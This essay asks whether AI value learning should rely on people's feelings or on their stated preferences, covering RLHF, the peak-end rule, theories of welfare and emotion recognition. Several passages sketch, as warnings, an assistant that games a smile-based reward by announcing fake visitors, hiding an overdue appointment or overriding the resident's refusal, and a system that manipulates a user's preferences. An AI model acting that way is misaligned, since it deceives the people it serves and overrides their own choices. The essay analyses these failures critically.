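# Learning What Is Good for Others from Their Feelings Rather Than Their Stated Preferences

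## The problem and the chain from event to feeling to action

In value learning, an AI system infers what to aim at from evidence about people, instead of being given a fixed goal. Most of that evidence today consists of stated judgements, such as which of two answers a person says is better. A smaller line of research uses people's feelings as evidence. People smile, wince or fall silent in response to what happens to them, often without meaning to communicate anything, and a system with a camera or microphone can record these reactions.

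Evidence from a person's feelings can conflict with her stated preferences. Suppose a home assistant program can see and hear a resident, answer her phone and arrange her week. She has told it that she wants no visitors, but people occasionally come anyway, and she looks brighter whenever they do. A friend then rings to ask whether to drop by on Thursday. What should the assistant have learnt about whether visits are good for her?

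It could take her at her word, or it could conclude that she is wrong about what she enjoys and say yes to the friend. But she may brighten out of good manners, or enjoy the hour and have a bad night afterward, or like company well enough but still want the time alone for something she cares about more. These explanations call for different answers to the friend, and the recordings of her face are consistent with all of them.

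### Wants, feelings and welfare

The assistant's purpose is to serve the resident's welfare, which is how well her life is going for her ("wellbeing" means the same here). No instrument measures it. Her stated preference is what she says she wants, in this case no visitors. Her revealed preference is what her choices suggest she wants. If she opens the door every time the bell rings, though she could ignore it, an economist might infer that she prefers company. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace this idea to rational choice theory, which is meant to derive what people prefer from what they choose, and to put a number on how much they prefer it.

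Affect is feeling in the broad sense, including emotions, moods, pleasure and pain. Its valence is how pleasant or unpleasant it is. The assistant observes only expressions, which are outward signs such as her brightness or, more generally, a person's face, voice, posture or pulse, and it may try to read the feeling from them.

### How systems learn stated preferences

Most preference learning today feeds into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The system observes a state, takes an action, reaches a new state and receives a reward set by a rule called the reward function. Over many rounds, it comes to favour the actions that bring the largest total reward. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what reward function would suit a household robot that helps people, and it is hard to think of a good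 one. A robot rewarded for every visit the resident receives would crowd her sitting room, while one rewarded for quiet would isolate her. Systems also find loopholes in such rules and collect high rewards for results that nobody wanted.

One way to address this is to learn the reward function from people. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the environment supplies no reward. Instead, a human overseer watches two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. The system is trained to produce behaviour the overseer would pick, using as few comparisons as possible. Developers of language models adopted the method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe in three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then have the first model generate answers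 and adjust it towards those that the reward model scores highly.

The fitting step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose the assistant has drafted two replies to the friend. Reply A declines politely, and reply B suggests half an hour on Thursday. The reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that the resident prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to her choice. If she picks A, the penalty is 0.20 and the scores change little. If she picks B, the penalty is 1.70 and the correction to the score gap is about four and a half times as large.

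The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%. The scores therefore have no zero point, and one option wins even when both are harmful. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often merely the better of those on offer. Valence, at least on its face, does have a zero point, since pleasant and unpleasant lie on either side of neutral.

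The size of the gap is also easy to misread, because it depends on how consistently the resident picks one reply rather than on how much she cares. If she picks A in eight comparisons out of ten, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4. If she picks A all ten times, fitting that pair alone pushes the gap up without limit, even if she barely cares which reply goes out. Some labelling interfaces ask people how strongly they prefer one answer, but developers have commonly reduced that rating to a plain A or B before training.

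Revealed preferences are modeled with much the same mathematics. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the standard model, called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 a person chooses at random, and as β grows they choose the best option more reliably. With two options, and β multiplied into the scores, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again. The same model can therefore cover both actions, such as opening a door, and answers to a questionnaire. In both cases it assumes that people choose what they value most, with some noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject that assumption as too simple, and they warn that preferences pooled from many people may fail to track welfare.

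The recipe is now one part of a longer process, which Lambert describes as also including training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) covers a newer type of reward model that writes a critique of an answer and then derives a score from the critique. Paid professionals supply much of the human comparison data, and other AI models supply further comparisons in a proportion that the companies do not disclose. A newly installed home assistant would therefore start with the preferences of strangers and would have to learn everything about this resident in her house.

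### Why feelings attract designers

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, note that requests for feedback can disrupt a conversation, and most users never volunteer any. But people react to machines without being asked. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, observe that people scowl at robot vacuum cleaners and scold automatic doors whether or not anything is learning from them. A system that could interpret these reactions could learn from them without asking people to do anything extra. Cui, Zhang and colleagues expect such reactions to carry less information per minute than deliberate teaching, and perhaps to be harder to interpret, but people produce them continually.

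Some evidence suggests that involuntary signals add information. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), researchers recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid online workers who put 1,336 questions to language models. A reward model that used only the text of the answers predicted the workers' preferences with a low 55% accuracy, and adding the mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. But gaze shows attention at least as directly as it shows liking, so the result supports learning from unplanned behaviour in general more than learning from feelings.

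The second attraction of learning from feelings is that they respond to events as they happen. When the resident says she wants no visitors, she is predicting how a visit would go, perhaps from one tedious afternoon years ago, whereas her brightness during a visit is a reaction to that visit. Comparisons of written answers also rely on prediction, because a labeller who prefers one piece of advice to another usually judges it before anybody has acted on it.

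Beings without language also have feelings. A baby, a dog, or a person who has lost the power of speech cannot compare two drafts and state a preference, but each recoils from some things and relaxes around others.

However, signals that are easy to collect are ambiguous. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that the absence of a reaction does not show dislike, and that the chance of a reaction depends on the situation. People copy a good factual answer, but in open conversation they rarely copy anything, however pleased they are. If the resident's face stays still during a phone call, the assistant has learnt very little about how the resident feels about phone calls. Liu and colleagues tried to learn from implicit feedback in ordinary chat logs, such as a follow-up that shows the user wanted clarification. Using the content of these remarks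 helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

### The chain

Between the visit and anything the assistant might do about visits stand several steps:

event → appraisal → felt state → expression → sensor reading → welfare estimate → action

Each arrow is a link that can break.

1. Event to appraisal. An appraisal is a person's own judgement of an event against their goals, expectations and beliefs, and it can rest on a mistake, as when the resident takes a swindler for a friend.
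2. Appraisal to felt state. Pain, tiredness or medication can flatten or sharpen the feeling, so that a visit she judges welcome brings her no pleasure.
3. Felt state to expression. She may smile out of politeness, or be delighted and keep a straight face.
4. Expression to sensor reading. The camera may miss a brief expression, or the software may classify a grimace as a smile.
5. Sensor reading to welfare estimate. The assistant may credit the visitor when it was the cake that pleased her, or let one bright hour outweigh the exhausted evening that followed.
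6. Welfare estimate to action. Even with a sound estimate the assistant can act badly, for instance by inviting people behind her back.

The feeling in the middle of the chain is hard to identify even in a laboratory. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can mean several things, including satisfaction, encouragement, amusement and frustration. Reactions may lag behind an event, or come before it if the person anticipates it. Some last less than half a second. A person at home is usually reacting to several things at once, most of which have nothing to do with the machine.

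Small errors at each link add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first five links held nine times in ten, independently of the others. The chain from event to welfare estimate would then hold about 59% of the time. Stated preferences also depend on a chain, since the resident must foresee how visits will go, know what she wants, speak frankly and be understood. The useful comparison is between the points where each chain fails, because a second source of evidence helps most where the first is weak.

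### Feeling as evidence and feeling as target

The last link, from feeling to action, depends on an implicit choice that the designer makes before the assistant observes anything. The assistant can use an observed feeling as a clue to something it can't observe, such as the resident's welfare, and then try to serve that, which is feeling as evidence. Or the designer can reward the assistant directly for producing the feeling or a sign of it, which is feeling as target.

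*Superintelligence 21*, a discussion guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, illustrates the difference between a plain reinforcement learner and a value learner with an AI system whose owner says that some of its actions are "friendly". A reinforcement learner rewarded by the word would do whatever gets the owner to say it. A value learner would treat the word as a clue to something else. It would gain nothing by tricking the owner into saying "friendly", because the trick would make the word a worse clue. It might also do things for which it expected no praise, if everything it had learnt supported them.

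Suppose the signal is now brightness instead of the word, where S is the brightness the camera registers and W is the resident's welfare. An assistant that treats feeling as the target picks the action with the highest expected S. An assistant that treats feeling as evidence picks the action with the highest expected W, given every S it has seen so far and what it knows about how each came about. The two behave alike as long as brightness rises only when welfare does, but they diverge once some action can raise S other than by improving W.

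If news of a visit also cheers the resident up, an assistant whose target is S can raise S by announcing visitors every morning, including some who are not coming. It can also keep S high by accepting the friend's offer whatever the resident has said, and by not reminding her of an overdue hospital appointment. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed building machines around roughly this kind of signal, human happiness as read from faces and voices. An assistant that treats S as evidence gains nothing from false announcements, because it takes into account what caused her brighter mood. It would remind her of the appointment, and would probably tell her that she seemed to enjoy the last visit and ask whether the friend may come on Thursday.

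Readers of the guide disputed whether the distinction holds once a system is trained. One commenter argued that the word "friendly" is what makes a case count as a positive example, so a system that extorts the word has generalised correctly from its data. The reply was that this depends on the system's own model of the word. If the model treats the word as a consequence of what matters, then forcing someone to say it changes nothing that matters. The commenter has a point about systems that learn only from labels. Smiles and welfare usually rise together, so the data fit both readings, and the designer has to build in the difference. The formulation by Cui and colleagues does this in theory. It gives the person a hidden reward function and treats each reaction as an observation whose probability depends on that function and on what has just happened. The agent aims for a high total reward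 under the hidden function, and smiles in themselves add nothing to that total.

Reading feelings accurately would not fix the other approach, which is to maximise satisfaction as the person experiences it at each moment. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that do this and assumes they read satisfaction without error. In its example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates exposure at −100, but the first exposure changes him, and he then rates each further one at +100. Over any stretch longer than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him and keep exposing him. An assistant scored on the resident's contentment hour by hour has the same incentive to make her easier to please.

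Holding the resident to her first instruction also has a drawback. A system that learns a person's preferences once and then maximises them indefinitely tends to lock them in, so she would go on living without visitors long after she had changed her mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which version of a person a system should serve, and each either rewarded some influence the person might object to or made the system too cautious to be of much use. Even if the assistant treats her brightness as evidence, it still needs a rule for which version of her to serve if two months of visits change her from wanting solitude to wanting company.

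## Wants, reports and feelings: which of them shows a person's good

An assistant built to serve the resident can go by what she chooses, what she says or how she seems to feel. Which one the designer picks matters because the three sometimes disagree. Psychologists and economists have spent decades measuring by how much.

### Lived pain and remembered pain

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices, which is what modern economists mean by the word. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant in 1789. Their example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls back his hand, but by the next morning he has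 forgotten the shock and is equally willing to use either toaster. An observer could learn from his gasps, but not from his choices, that one toaster hurts him.

People with ordinary memories make a milder version of this mistake. In a 1993 experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people put a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14°C. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds but continued for another 30, during which the experimenter secretly let the water warm to 15°C. People used a different hand for each trial, and half did the long trial first. They recorded their pain throughout on a scale from 0 to 14. The experimenters later told them they would have to repeat one of the trials and let them choose which.

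Of the 32 people, 22 (69%) chose to repeat the long trial, as did 65% of 37 new people who went through the experiment without recording their pain. The long trial contains all the pain of the short one plus more, so nobody who wants less pain should choose it. They weren't seeking the extra half-minute, since all of them pulled their hands out as soon as they could and nobody described it as pleasant.

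Kahneman and colleagues explain the result with the peak-end rule. People judge a past episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its end, and they give almost no weight to how long it lasted. For the 21 people who felt clear relief as the water warmed, the average pain was 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If 8.5 was also the peak, the short trial has a remembered score of (8.5 + 8.5)/2 = 8.5 and the long trial has (8.5 + 4.4)/2 = 6.45, so the long trial seems milder. Seventeen of these 21 people chose the long trial, compared with only five of the 11 who felt no clear relief.

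What would a correct total look like? Kahneman and colleagues start from three assumptions: a neutral stretch adds nothing, an improvement at any moment never makes the whole worse, and swapping one part of an episode for a better part always improves the whole. From these it follows that the total is a sum over time,

U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is the feeling at moment t and v is a rescaling that keeps neutral feelings at zero. If the pain scale needs no rescaling and the pain fell steadily, the last 30 seconds added about 30 × 6.45, or 194 units, to the total pain of the long trial.

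The same arithmetic applies to the resident. If a visit brings one pleasant hour and then six uncomfortable hours in the night, the total is positive only if the pleasure was on average more than six times as intense as the discomfort. She may not weigh the hours that way when she remembers the visit. She could say "no visitors" because one long, pleasant afternoon ended with a quarrel at the door. An assistant that records the whole afternoon has information about duration that is missing from her verdict.

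An observer can follow another person's strong pain fairly well, at least when its cause is obvious. In a study of colonoscopy (bowel examination), an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute. The average of the peak and end estimates for each patient correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own judgments afterward. Among patients who rated their own discomfort every minute, the same kind of average correlated at 0.67 with their later judgments.

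In a later trial, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination for half of the 682 patients, without telling them. The extra minute was uncomfortable but, for many, less painful than what came before, and the patients who had it later rated the whole procedure as less bad. The researchers hoped that a better memory would make patients more willing to come back for examinations they needed. An assistant would approve of the extra minute if it served patients' remembered feelings, but not if it served only their feelings at the time.

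*Back to Kahneman* questions how often adding up momentary feelings is appropriate. The total is valid only if the momentary measure captures everything that matters about the moment and the value of an episode doesn't depend on the episodes around it. An hour with an old friend may fail both conditions, because much of its value comes from the forty years before it. Kahneman and colleagues themselves offer the total as a standard only where someone has separately judged that feelings are the right thing to count.

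### Forecasts and cravings

People's forecasts of their own feelings, like the one behind the resident's refusal of visitors, are considered unreliable. According to *Using emotion to guide decisions*, people typically overestimate how long they will suffer after a break-up, how happy a higher income will make them and how much they will enjoy a holiday. When they imagine the holiday, they think of the sunset over the beach and forget the sunburn and the wet, sandy clothes. They also underestimate how quickly they will get used to things. *Time heals all wounds?* reports the same exaggeration in people's forecasts of how they will feel about exam grades, pregnancy tests and diets.

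Researchers disagree about how large the error is. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* reports an objection by Levine and colleagues, who attribute much of it to the questionnaires. People can predict fairly accurately how they will feel about an event, but many studies compare that prediction with how they later feel in general. A voter may correctly predict that she will be miserable whenever she thinks about an election result, and still have a cheerful week. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* finds that people overestimate their feelings in some studies, underestimate them in others and are sometimes accurate. An assistant therefore cannot correct the resident's predictions by a fixed amount. It could also make the same mistake as the questionnaires. A camera records how she feels in general while a visitor is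 there, but she may have refused the visit because she correctly predicted how she would feel about being visited.

Choices can also mislead because wanting something and enjoying it depend on partly separate systems in the brain. In the 1980s, most researchers thought that dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, produced pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* recounts that Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, who proposed the theory, believed this too. But this view fitted addiction badly, because it implied that if drugs made the dopamine system more sensitive, addicts would enjoy their drug more and need less of it.

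Experiments on taste led researchers to distinguish the urge to pursue a reward from the pleasure of getting it. Rats and human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can measure liking without relying on choice. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant pathways stopped eating on their own, but their faces still responded to sweetness as before. Berridge concluded that dopamine produces an urge towards rewards and the cues that predict them, which he calls "wanting". *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that the quotation marks distinguish this urge from ordinary wanting, in which a person has a goal in mind. "Liking" depends on much smaller and more fragile circuits, and *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* suggests that this may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense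 desires.

Suppose the resident reaches for her tablet forty times a day. This shows that she has a strong urge to use it, but not whether she enjoys what she finds there. An eager face as the screen lights up doesn't show whether she enjoys it either, because it may express the same urge. The assistant would learn more from her expression ten minutes later.

### Choosing what one expects to enjoy less

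When wants and feelings conflict because of faulty memory, bad forecasting or craving, feelings are usually the better guide to a person's good. But some people knowingly choose what they expect to enjoy less, so not every conflict has these causes.

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave 2,699 people hypothetical choices. The respondents were patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and Cornell students. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 a year with seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a similar job paying $140,000 with six. Most respondents said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier. The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average, and expected happiness predicted choices better than any other factor in the study.

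When the students' choices conflicted with their expected happiness, they mostly chose money or a practical career over what they thought would make them happier. Among the Cornell students who expected the two jobs to differ in happiness, 23% thought they would be happier with more sleep but would take the money, while 1% did the opposite. When the choice was between following an interest and a more practical career, 35% would take the career despite expecting the interest to make them happier, and 3% did the opposite. In a choice between an apple and an orange, included as a check, the answers conflicted in only 5% of cases, so carelessness can't explain much of the conflict in the other choices.

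Bad forecasting can't explain these conflicts either, because both answers rest on the same beliefs about the future. Benjamin and colleagues found that people's choices also followed their expected sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status. The psychologist Christopher Hsee has proposed another explanation, that people making a choice give too little weight to feelings and too much to things they can count. Benjamin's study offers some support for this, since in all seven scenarios that involved money, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. Hsee's account fits less well with the weight they gave to purpose and family. The results for duty were mixed. More students gave up a concert they expected to enjoy for a birthday than the reverse, but more of the Denver patients chose a concert over a duty that they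 thought would leave them happier. All of these choices were hypothetical, and people may act differently when they have to live with the result.

### What might make a life go well

Is the student who picks the practical career making a mistake? That depends on what welfare is, and philosophers have several competing theories.

According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. If this is right, an assistant that reads a person's feelings correctly is reading the person's good itself, and only has to estimate how the feelings add up. But the feelings may be hard to read. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses Fred Feldman's example of Stoicus, a quiet philosopher who wants peace and contemplation and has no interest in sensory pleasure. Feldman, a hedonist, counts Stoicus as well off because he is pleased with his peaceful life, and being pleased about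 something is a kind of pleasure even when it brings no thrill. An assistant watching Stoicus through a camera could miss this pleasure, because it would see only a man sitting still.

Daniel Haybron (2008), in *The Pursuit of Unhappiness*, identifies happiness with a person's overall emotional condition, which includes her deeper emotions, her moods and her readiness to fall into them. It covers whether she is at ease or anxious, absorbed or listless, joyful or sad. The small pleasure of eating a biscuit hardly counts, because it leaves that condition as it was. On this theory a single smile is only one sign of happiness, and the assistant would need to watch the resident for weeks to tell whether she was happy. Even then it would know only part of her good, because Haybron regards happiness as central to welfare but not the whole of it.

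Desire satisfaction theories hold that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. In the simplest version, her actual desires count, even those that rest on errors, such as the desire to drink from a glass that she doesn't know is poisoned. The informed version counts the desires she would have if she knew the facts and thought clearly. In both versions, feelings are mostly evidence of whether she got what she wanted. Delight suggests that she did, and disappointment suggests that she didn't, or that she misjudged what she wanted. Feelings can matter more when the desire is about a feeling, such as wanting a headache to stop. Chris Heathwood gives them a larger role in every case, because he argues that a desire contributes to welfare only if it involves genuine attraction to a thing, rather than a mere disposition to pursue it.

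The informed version is hard for the assistant to apply, because nobody can observe what a resident would want if she were fully informed. At best, it can watch how her wishes change as she learns more, for instance after a visit she had expected to dislike.

Objective list theories name certain things as good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Common entries are friendship, knowledge, achievement and pleasure. On these theories, pleasant feelings are one part of her good and at best a clue to the other parts, as when her ease with a friend suggests that the friendship is real. Critics find it odd that something could benefit a person who is unmoved by it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) adds perfectionist theories, in which the good life consists of using human capacities excellently. On these theories too, a feeling is mainly a clue to a person's good.

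A designer can conclude that feelings matter without settling this debate. According to almost all these theories, great suffering is bad for a person, whether as the harm itself, as an item on the list or as something she desperately wants to end. Treating feelings as evidence of her good is therefore compatible with each theory. Making feelings the target makes sense only under hedonism, and even then the outward signs being measured must match what she feels.

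### The experience machine

The best-known argument against hedonism comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that can give you any experiences you like. While connected, you would believe you were writing a great novel or making friends, but you would be floating in a tank. Many people say they would not plug in for life. If nothing counted except how experiences feel, they would be turning down the better life, so something else seems to count too.

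A person in the machine could have exactly the same feelings as someone who really wrote the novel. An assistant that learned only from feelings couldn't tell the two lives apart, even if it read those feelings perfectly.

Hedonists reply that people may refuse the machine for other reasons. Someone may depend on them, which has no bearing on whether the machine would be good for them, or they may not quite believe that it would work. Matthew Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) argues that people become attached to reality because keeping in touch with the facts tends to make them happier. They come to value that contact for its own sake, and still value it when they imagine the machine, where it would bring no extra happiness.

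Another reply is that people simply prefer the life they already have, a tendency known as status quo bias. Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* by reversing the story. He told small groups of people that they had been living in the machine all along and asked whether they would leave. When he said only that their real life was unlike the one they knew, 46% would stay. That rose to 87% when he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and half would stay when he said they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

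These answers don't fit well with a strong preference for reality. They also don't show that people care only about pleasure, since 54% would leave for a real life they knew almost nothing about. Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, asked about a stranger's life instead, in a story where neither option was the familiar one. Opinion divided fairly evenly, and he concluded that the case gives no strong evidence for or against theories that locate welfare in the mind. The machine itself also puts some people off. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018), in *Nozick's Experience Machine*, found that 29% would enter the machine, but 53% would take a pill that gave them similar experiences. The thought experiment is therefore weaker evidence against hedonism than it once appeared, though a poll can't settle what welfare is.

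### The deceived spouse and the person who expects little

Status quo bias has less influence on cases where nobody has to change lives. Imagine a man who is content in his marriage and believes his wife loves him, when in fact she has despised him for years and hides it from him. A second man has exactly the same feelings, but his wife really does love him. A hedonist has to say that the two lives are equally good, yet many people would say the second man is better off.

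The other theories can explain why the deceived man's life might be worse. He wanted to be loved, and feeling loved doesn't satisfy that desire. He also lacks a loving relationship, which would appear on most objective lists. For Haybron, the two men are equally happy, but one may have the better life.

The hedonist can answer that our judgement draws on real affairs, in which secrets come out and cause misery. We also blame the wife, and we can easily mistake a wrong done to the man for a loss in his welfare. Feldman considers a compromise that gives more weight to pleasure taken in something true than to pleasure taken in something false. This fits the common judgement, but it means that the man's feelings alone no longer determine how well his life is going.

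In the chain from event to action, the error is in the man's appraisal, because he has judged his marriage on false information. Every later link could work perfectly. An assistant would need to know the facts of the marriage and how much he cares about them. If he found out, his grief would be strong evidence of how much he had cared during the years when he looked content.

Feelings and wants can also both mislead us about a person's good. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued that people adjust their desires to what is available to them, and philosophers call these adjusted desires adaptive preferences. For example, a woman whose family never let her go to school might say she has no use for schooling and not feel the lack of it. Judged by her actual desires, she is missing nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites feminist and critical race scholars who don't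 take such preferences at face value, because unequal power has shaped what people want from work, what they think they owe to others and whether they speak up for themselves.

A hedonist can say that school might have given her more pleasure than she has now, even if she is content. They can also say that people in hardship often adapt only in part, since hunger and exhaustion can go on hurting long after someone has stopped wishing for a different life. Where that happens, feelings are better evidence of a person's good than wants are. But moods also adapt to circumstances, and if hers has adapted completely, her face will show the same contentment that she reports.

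That agreement could badly mislead an assistant. Suppose her words and her face are each four times as likely to seem contented if her life is going well as if it isn't. If they were independent, together they would favour a good life by 16 to 1. If a lifetime of low expectations shaped both in the same way, the second would add no evidence, and the odds would still be 4 to 1.

Appealing to informed desires may not help her either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a preference that has adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment needn't contain a factual mistake that better information would correct. An objective list gives the clearest answer, that she is deprived whatever she feels. But somebody has to write the list, and the people who write it may have no more right to decide what is good for her than her family had.

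### Preferences as the aim of alignment

Training AI systems on people's comparisons relies on an idea similar to the view that welfare is desire satisfaction, though developers who use this method seldom argue for that view. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) traces the idea to a tradition in economics that uses satisfied preferences as a stand-in for welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the approach preferentism.

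One of their objections is that a preference contains very little information, because it ranks two options without the reason for the ranking. If the resident prefers the reply that turns her friend away, she may be tired, she may dislike him, or she may be keeping her afternoons free for work, and we would expect something different next week depending on which reason is true. They suggest modelling a decision in three steps: a person evaluates the options by each relevant value, weighs those values against each other as far as she can, and then decides.

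Sometimes a person can't rank two options by weighing them against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better and still not regard them as equally good. A single reward score can't represent this, because two scores are either equal or one is higher.

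Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that the comparisons used in training often aren't about anyone's welfare. A labeller who decides which answer follows the instructions better is judging a product against a standard. Even when the question is personal, it may be too narrow. Most users might say they would enjoy a system that writes copyrighted stories, but also judge that, all things considered, it shouldn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have AI systems follow norms that suit their role and that the people they affect have agreed on. A good assistant, for instance, wouldn't pretend to know which of two incomparable options was better, and it would put a person's deeper values ahead of a passing request.

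Replacing preferences with feelings would leave many of these problems unsolved. Rating experiences by valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant they are, puts them all on a single scale, which again requires that everything can be compared. We also learn as little about a person's reasons from a feeling's place on that scale as from a preference ranking. Grief and boredom might be equally unpleasant, but a grieving person needs very different help from a bored one.

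*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that role norms can be incomparable, just as a person's values can. An assistant that must be both honest and kind may face a choice that neither norm settles. The paper adds that records of behaviour don't reveal such cases, since someone who picks one option may have found the two incomparable, found them equal or been unsure. Li warns that asking communities to negotiate the norms could be unfair, because the quality of the result could depend on how well a community can organise the discussion.

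Others have extended the criticism. *Position* (2026) argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, and says that training on people's preferences leads to flattery and deception and averages away contested judgements. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that even methods designed for a plurality of values treat people's preferences as uniform and fixed. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as layers, from passing urges through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values, all of which can change as people use technology. A system could then satisfy every wish people express by shaping those wishes, and *Constructive Alignment* observes that a measure of satisfaction wouldn't reveal this. Kanwal and Tran would therefore regulate how AI systems influence what people come to want. One of their tests is whether people endorse the change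 on reflection, but that endorsement is itself a kind of preference.

### The case for preferences

People have a claim to run their own lives even if they run them badly. If the resident wants no visitors, her refusal counts because it is her home, even if company would cheer her up. Her stated preference therefore grants or withholds permission, as well as giving evidence about her welfare. Her feelings can only give evidence, since she may brighten when a guest appears without having invited them. This doesn't settle how firmly a refusal should bind an assistant, but a system that went by feelings alone couldn't represent a refusal at all.

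People can also have preferences about things they will never experience, as when a parent wants her children to thrive after her death. Suppose the resident turns visitors away because she is writing a family history for her grandchildren. The work is often tedious, and the camera records her frowning through long afternoons and smiling whenever someone interrupts. An assistant that maximised pleasant feelings would fill her week with visitors. Even if it read her feelings correctly, it would have misunderstood what she was doing with her time.

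But satisfying a preference does not always improve the life of the person who holds it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines that you meet a stranger with a serious illness and hope she recovers. Years later she does, but you never hear of it. Your desire has been fulfilled, yet it is hard to believe that this has made your own life better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related distinction between welfare preferences, which concern a person's own good, and preferences about what is best all things considered.

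The family history seems closer to the resident's own good than the stranger's recovery is to yours, because she has spent her days on it. The assistant can see this only if it knows why she wants the afternoons free, which it could learn by asking her.

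## Reading a feeling from a face, a voice, a text or a body

Emotion recognition is the attempt to infer a feeling from an outward sign. While the resident works on her family history, for example, the camera records that her eyebrows are low and drawn together. Software can detect this frown fairly well, but it is much harder to tell whether she is annoyed, struggling to see in poor light or just concentrating. The answer determines what the assistant can learn from her long afternoons about what is good for her.

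### How a recognition system works

A face-reading system first finds the face in each frame of a video. Some systems then measure particular movements, usually with the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It describes facial movements without interpreting them, using numbered action units, each corresponding to a muscle or a small group of muscles. Unit 4 lowers the brow, unit 6 raises the cheeks and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. Units 6 and 12 together make the Duchenne smile, which wrinkles the skin beside the eyes and is treated by many people as the mark of genuine happiness.

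Human coders train for weeks to code facial movements, and software now does part of this work. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that programs agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, frontal, posed faces. In a 2017 contest with less controlled pictures, the accuracy of 38 programs was below 83%. Their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts both missed movements and false alarms, was below 0.65. The F1 score is more informative here because a program can achieve high accuracy on rare movements just by reporting that they are absent. Current software probably does better.

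Other systems skip the measuring and learn directly from the pixels. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) used a network of this type. Its training data came from English speakers in India, who watched 247,292 short clips of faces from YouTube and selected every label that seemed to fit. They gave 342,546 ratings, about 1.4 per clip. The network takes in up to a second of video and predicts, for each of 30 labels, what share of raters would choose it. An output of 0.7 for sadness means the network predicts that 70% of such raters would call the face sad.

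Voice systems work in much the same way, using pitch, loudness, speed and pauses as input, while text systems use words. The output can be a category, such as anger, or a valence score. A valence score is more useful for learning whether visits are good for the resident, but the assistant may need the category to decide how to help her after a bad one.

In most of these systems, the labels record observers' judgements of a person's feelings. The raters in India could not ask the people in the clips what they felt. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with observers, or with whoever made the test. *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* reports that healthy adults score about 80% on a standard set of emotion photographs. But the test's designers decided which answers were correct, and someone who poses a frightened face for a photographer may not be frightened. A system that reproduced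 the raters' judgements perfectly would still misjudge the resident whenever the raters would.

The research behind these systems has the same bias. *From seeing to showing*, a review of how people produce expressions, notes that the field has concentrated on how people perceive them. Adams and Weisbuch (2026), in *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research*, write that experimenters have relied almost exclusively on asking viewers to label faces with words. According to most theories, expressions evolved because they change what other people do, but researchers have rarely measured this effect.

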